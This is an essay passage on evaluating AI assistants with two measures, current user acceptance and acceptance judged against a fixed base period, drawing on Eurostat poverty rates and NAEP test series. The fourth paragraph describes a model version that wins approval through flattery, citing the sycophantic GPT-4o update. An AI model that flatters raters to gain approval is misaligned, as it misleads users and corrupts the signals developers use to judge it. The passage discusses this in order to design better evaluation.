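Suppose people accept 80% of an assistant's answers in January and 78% of a new version's in June. Over the same months, acceptance of the frozen references falls from 60% to 52%, a drop of about 0.33 in log-odds. Adding that drop back to the new version's log-odds raises its rate from 78% to about 83%. The new version is therefore better by January's standard, although the raw rates alone would make it look worse. The raw rates still matter because people have become harder to please and now accept fewer of the assistant's answers.

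Official statistics use similar pairs of measures. Eurostat's *At-risk-of-poverty rate* (2025) counts people with less than 60% of their country's current median income, so the threshold rises as the country gets richer. Eurostat also publishes a rate with the threshold anchored in a fixed year. If median income rises from €20,000 to €24,000 after inflation, the current threshold rises from €12,000 to €14,400. A person with €13,000 is below the current threshold but above the old one. Whether that person counts as poor depends on whether we are measuring living standards or income relative to everyone else.

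NAEP, the US testing programme for schoolchildren, runs one series of tests that has stayed largely the same for decades and another that changes with educational priorities. AIR's *NAEP Trends* compared the two series from 1990 to 2009 and found very similar trends. It could establish differences only in mathematics for younger pupils. A second measure may therefore add little for long periods, but NAEP had to run both series to show this.

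If current acceptance of an AI rises while the fixed-standard measure stays flat, people have become easier to please, and the developer shouldn't count the rise as an improvement. But the fixed-standard measure corrects only for changes in how people judge the references. A new version that wins approval through flattery scores higher on both measures. The two measures wouldn't have exposed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so developers still need separate checks for accuracy and harm.

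A fixed standard also becomes less informative as models improve. If Chatbot Arena voters had kept their May 2023 standards, they would have rejected both answers only about 3% of the time in August 2024, which leaves little room to tell good models from excellent ones. The developer would have to move the base period forward occasionally and publish both versions for the months where they overlap.

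A developer that publishes two numbers still has to choose which one to train on. It could use a fixed standard for accuracy and safety and let current ratings guide tone and format, where people's tastes should count for more. That division seems sensible, but nobody has tested it on ratings from several years, and some cases would still be disputed. For example, users might come to prefer short, confident answers because they have learned to trust the assistant, or because they have stopped checking what it says.
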